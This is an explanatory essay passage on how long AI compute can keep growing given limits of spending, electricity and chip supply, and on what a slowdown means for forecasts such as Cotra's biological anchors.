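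Most of the remaining growth in compute came from spending. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that the cost of the largest system rose 2.35 times a year, while the amount of computing a dollar bought rose about 1.4 times a year. At that rate, the largest system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030, which the post describes as unlikely unless AI has become a huge commercial success by then. If spending stops growing, compute will grow only about 1.4 times a year, as chips get cheaper.

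Total investment faces the same limit. After first-quarter results, Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, 77% more than the year before. American output is about $32 trillion a year. If it stood still, spending would pass it after

$$t = \frac{\ln(32{,}000/725)}{\ln 1.77} \approx 6.6 \text{ years}$$

or around 2033, and it would pass world output of about $120 trillion in 2035. Letting both economies grow by 5% a year delays these dates by less than a year. Starting from half the spending would delay them by 1.2 years.

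Nobody can spend more than the whole economy on data centres, so the growth rate must fall well before those dates. The present level indicates roughly how soon. The four companies' plans already amount to about 2.3% of American output, and another 17 months of growth at 77% a year would take them to 5%. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, say that the five largest American technology firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow in line with such investment. You and Bye calculate that AI revenue would match the present world economy in about six years if it kept tripling, so either its growth slows or AI changes the economy drastically, which is Hanson's rare case.

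Electricity supply would limit the trend at about the same time. In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest data centre in operation, at about 946 megawatts. Epoch has also estimated that the power needed for the largest training runs roughly doubles every year. American power stations generate about 500 gigawatts on average, so a single site that started at 946 megawatts and doubled yearly would use all of that in about nine years. In practice, its growth would slow much sooner, because permits, turbines and transmission lines take years to arrange.

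Developers can also grow by taking a larger share of the chips. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, half the 5-fold rate of the largest training runs. If runs stop getting longer, a developer that keeps up 5-fold growth must double its share of the supply every year. If it started with 1% of the world's AI computing power, it would need all of it after 6.6 years. If it started with 10%, it would need all of it after 3.3 years. The starting share matters a lot because the limit of 100% is so close. In an analysis of who uses AI computing power, Epoch AI expects that the leading companies could hold a much larger share within a few years, after which their growth would depend on total production.

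### When will growth in compute slow?

In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (February 2026), Ord expected a little slowing in 2026 and "appreciable slowing in 2027+". His reasoning was that companies had recently made fast gains by spending more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks with checkable answers. He thought they could increase this spending about tenfold before it matched the cost of the earlier stage of training, and perhaps tenfold again. If spending grew fivefold a year, it would rise a hundredfold in less than three years. He also warned that such training helps mainly with skills that are easy to check, so benchmarks may overstate progress on other skills.

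The evidence so far fits the first part of his forecast. In November 2026, Epoch's capabilities index was still rising by about 14 points a year, which is consistent with either a slowdown that has barely begun or no slowdown.

*Slowdown After 2028* puts the turning point slightly later and makes it sharper. From 2022 to 2028, compute for the largest systems grows about 2,000-fold. If it then grows 1.4 times a year, the next 2,000-fold increase takes until about 2050. One commenter argued that the later rate would be closer to 1.56 times a year, with chip production growing 1.3 times and chips improving 1.2 times. That would shorten the wait from 22 years to 17. Another commenter expected AI progress itself to slow only in 2031 or 2032, because companies need time to learn how to use the computing power they already have.

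A common reply is that better algorithms can replace additional chips as the source of growth. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a LessWrong post, assumes that each year algorithms make computing 3 times as effective and hardware improves by a factor of 1.4. At those rates, effective compute multiplies by 4.2 each year, or tenfold every 1.6 years, even if investment never rises again as a share of the economy.

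This reply is strong if algorithmic progress doesn't depend on growing compute, but it probably does to some extent. Researchers test ideas by training models, and the ideas that matter most may show their value only at large scale. The commenter who expected a delayed slowdown guessed, with low confidence, that if companies stopped adding computers and staff, the rate of algorithmic progress would halve in two or three years.

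AI research labour could fill the gap, since companies could run far more AI researchers than the number of people they could hire. But the two-input formula applies to research too, with researchers as $X$ and computing power for experiments as $Z$. Unlimited researchers can at most double the rate of progress if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, but there is no limit if it is 2. METR's estimate that Anthropic has been improving its models about twice as fast, mostly because of AI assistance, is compatible with both values. The elasticity may also change as AI gets better at choosing which experiments to run.

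### Ten orders of magnitude away

How much this matters depends on the distance to the threshold. The following table shows how long it would take to reach requirements 2, 5 and 10 orders of magnitude above the present level. In the slowdown cases, compute grows by a factor of 5 a year for three more years and by a factor of 1.4 a year after that.

| Growth | 2 orders away | 5 orders away | 10 orders away | Delay from a tenfold error in the requirement, at the final rate |
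|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times a year throughout | 2.9 years | 7.2 years | 14 years | 1.4 years |
| Slowdown after three years | 2.9 years | 23 years | 57 years | 6.8 years |
| Slowdown, but algorithms keep improving 3 times a year | 1.7 years | 5.4 years | 13 years | 1.6 years |

The slowdown doesn't change the forecast for a threshold only two orders of magnitude away, because AI reaches it before the slowdown begins, but it adds more than 40 years for a threshold ten orders away. It also makes the size of the requirement matter more, since a tenfold error then shifts the forecast by nearly seven years instead of 17 months. Most of that effect disappears if algorithms keep improving at their present rate, so disagreement about whether they will can change a long forecast by decades but has very little effect on a short one.

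The best-known forecast built on a distant requirement is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on "biological anchors". Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, wanted to know when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. She estimated the compute needed by comparing it with biological processes, ranging from a human lifetime of learning, at about $10^{24}$ operations, to all the computation in our ancestors' brains over the course of evolution, at about $10^{41}$. She spread her probabilities across these and several anchors in between, and got a median date of around 2050.

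Growth can turn an uncertainty of 17 orders of magnitude into a matter of decades or less, as Kurzweil argued about the brain. Cotra expected the price of computing to halve every two and a half years and the compute needed for a given result to halve every two to three years. She expected spending on the largest run to reach $1 billion by 2025 and then double every two years, up to a limit set by the size of the economy. Until spending reaches that limit, the three trends add up to about 1.3 doublings a year, so growth of 17 orders of magnitude takes 43 years. If compute grows 5 times a year and algorithms improve 3 times a year, as claimed more recently, the same growth would take about 14 years.

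Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, objected in 2021 to the anchors themselves. He argued that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that we can learn almost nothing about what one needs from the other. He pointed to Hans Moravec, a roboticist who used a similar comparison in the 1980s to predict human-level AI around 2010. If Yudkowsky is right, averaging several anchors doesn't help, because all of them are irrelevant.

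Events have since ruled out the simplest reading of the lowest anchor. *Slowdown After 2028* puts GPT-4's training at $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, which is 20 times the computation of a human lifetime on Cotra's figures, and the largest known run used 500 times that of a lifetime. Neither had an effect comparable to the industrial revolution. Cotra had given this anchor little weight. In 2022 she moved her median to about 2040, partly because she had come to think that training on short tasks might be enough, which lowered her estimate of the computation required.

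The highest anchor is 14.3 orders of magnitude above the largest known training run. Raw compute would reach it in about 20 years if it grew fivefold each year, and in about 87 years if growth slowed to 1.4-fold a year after the first three years.
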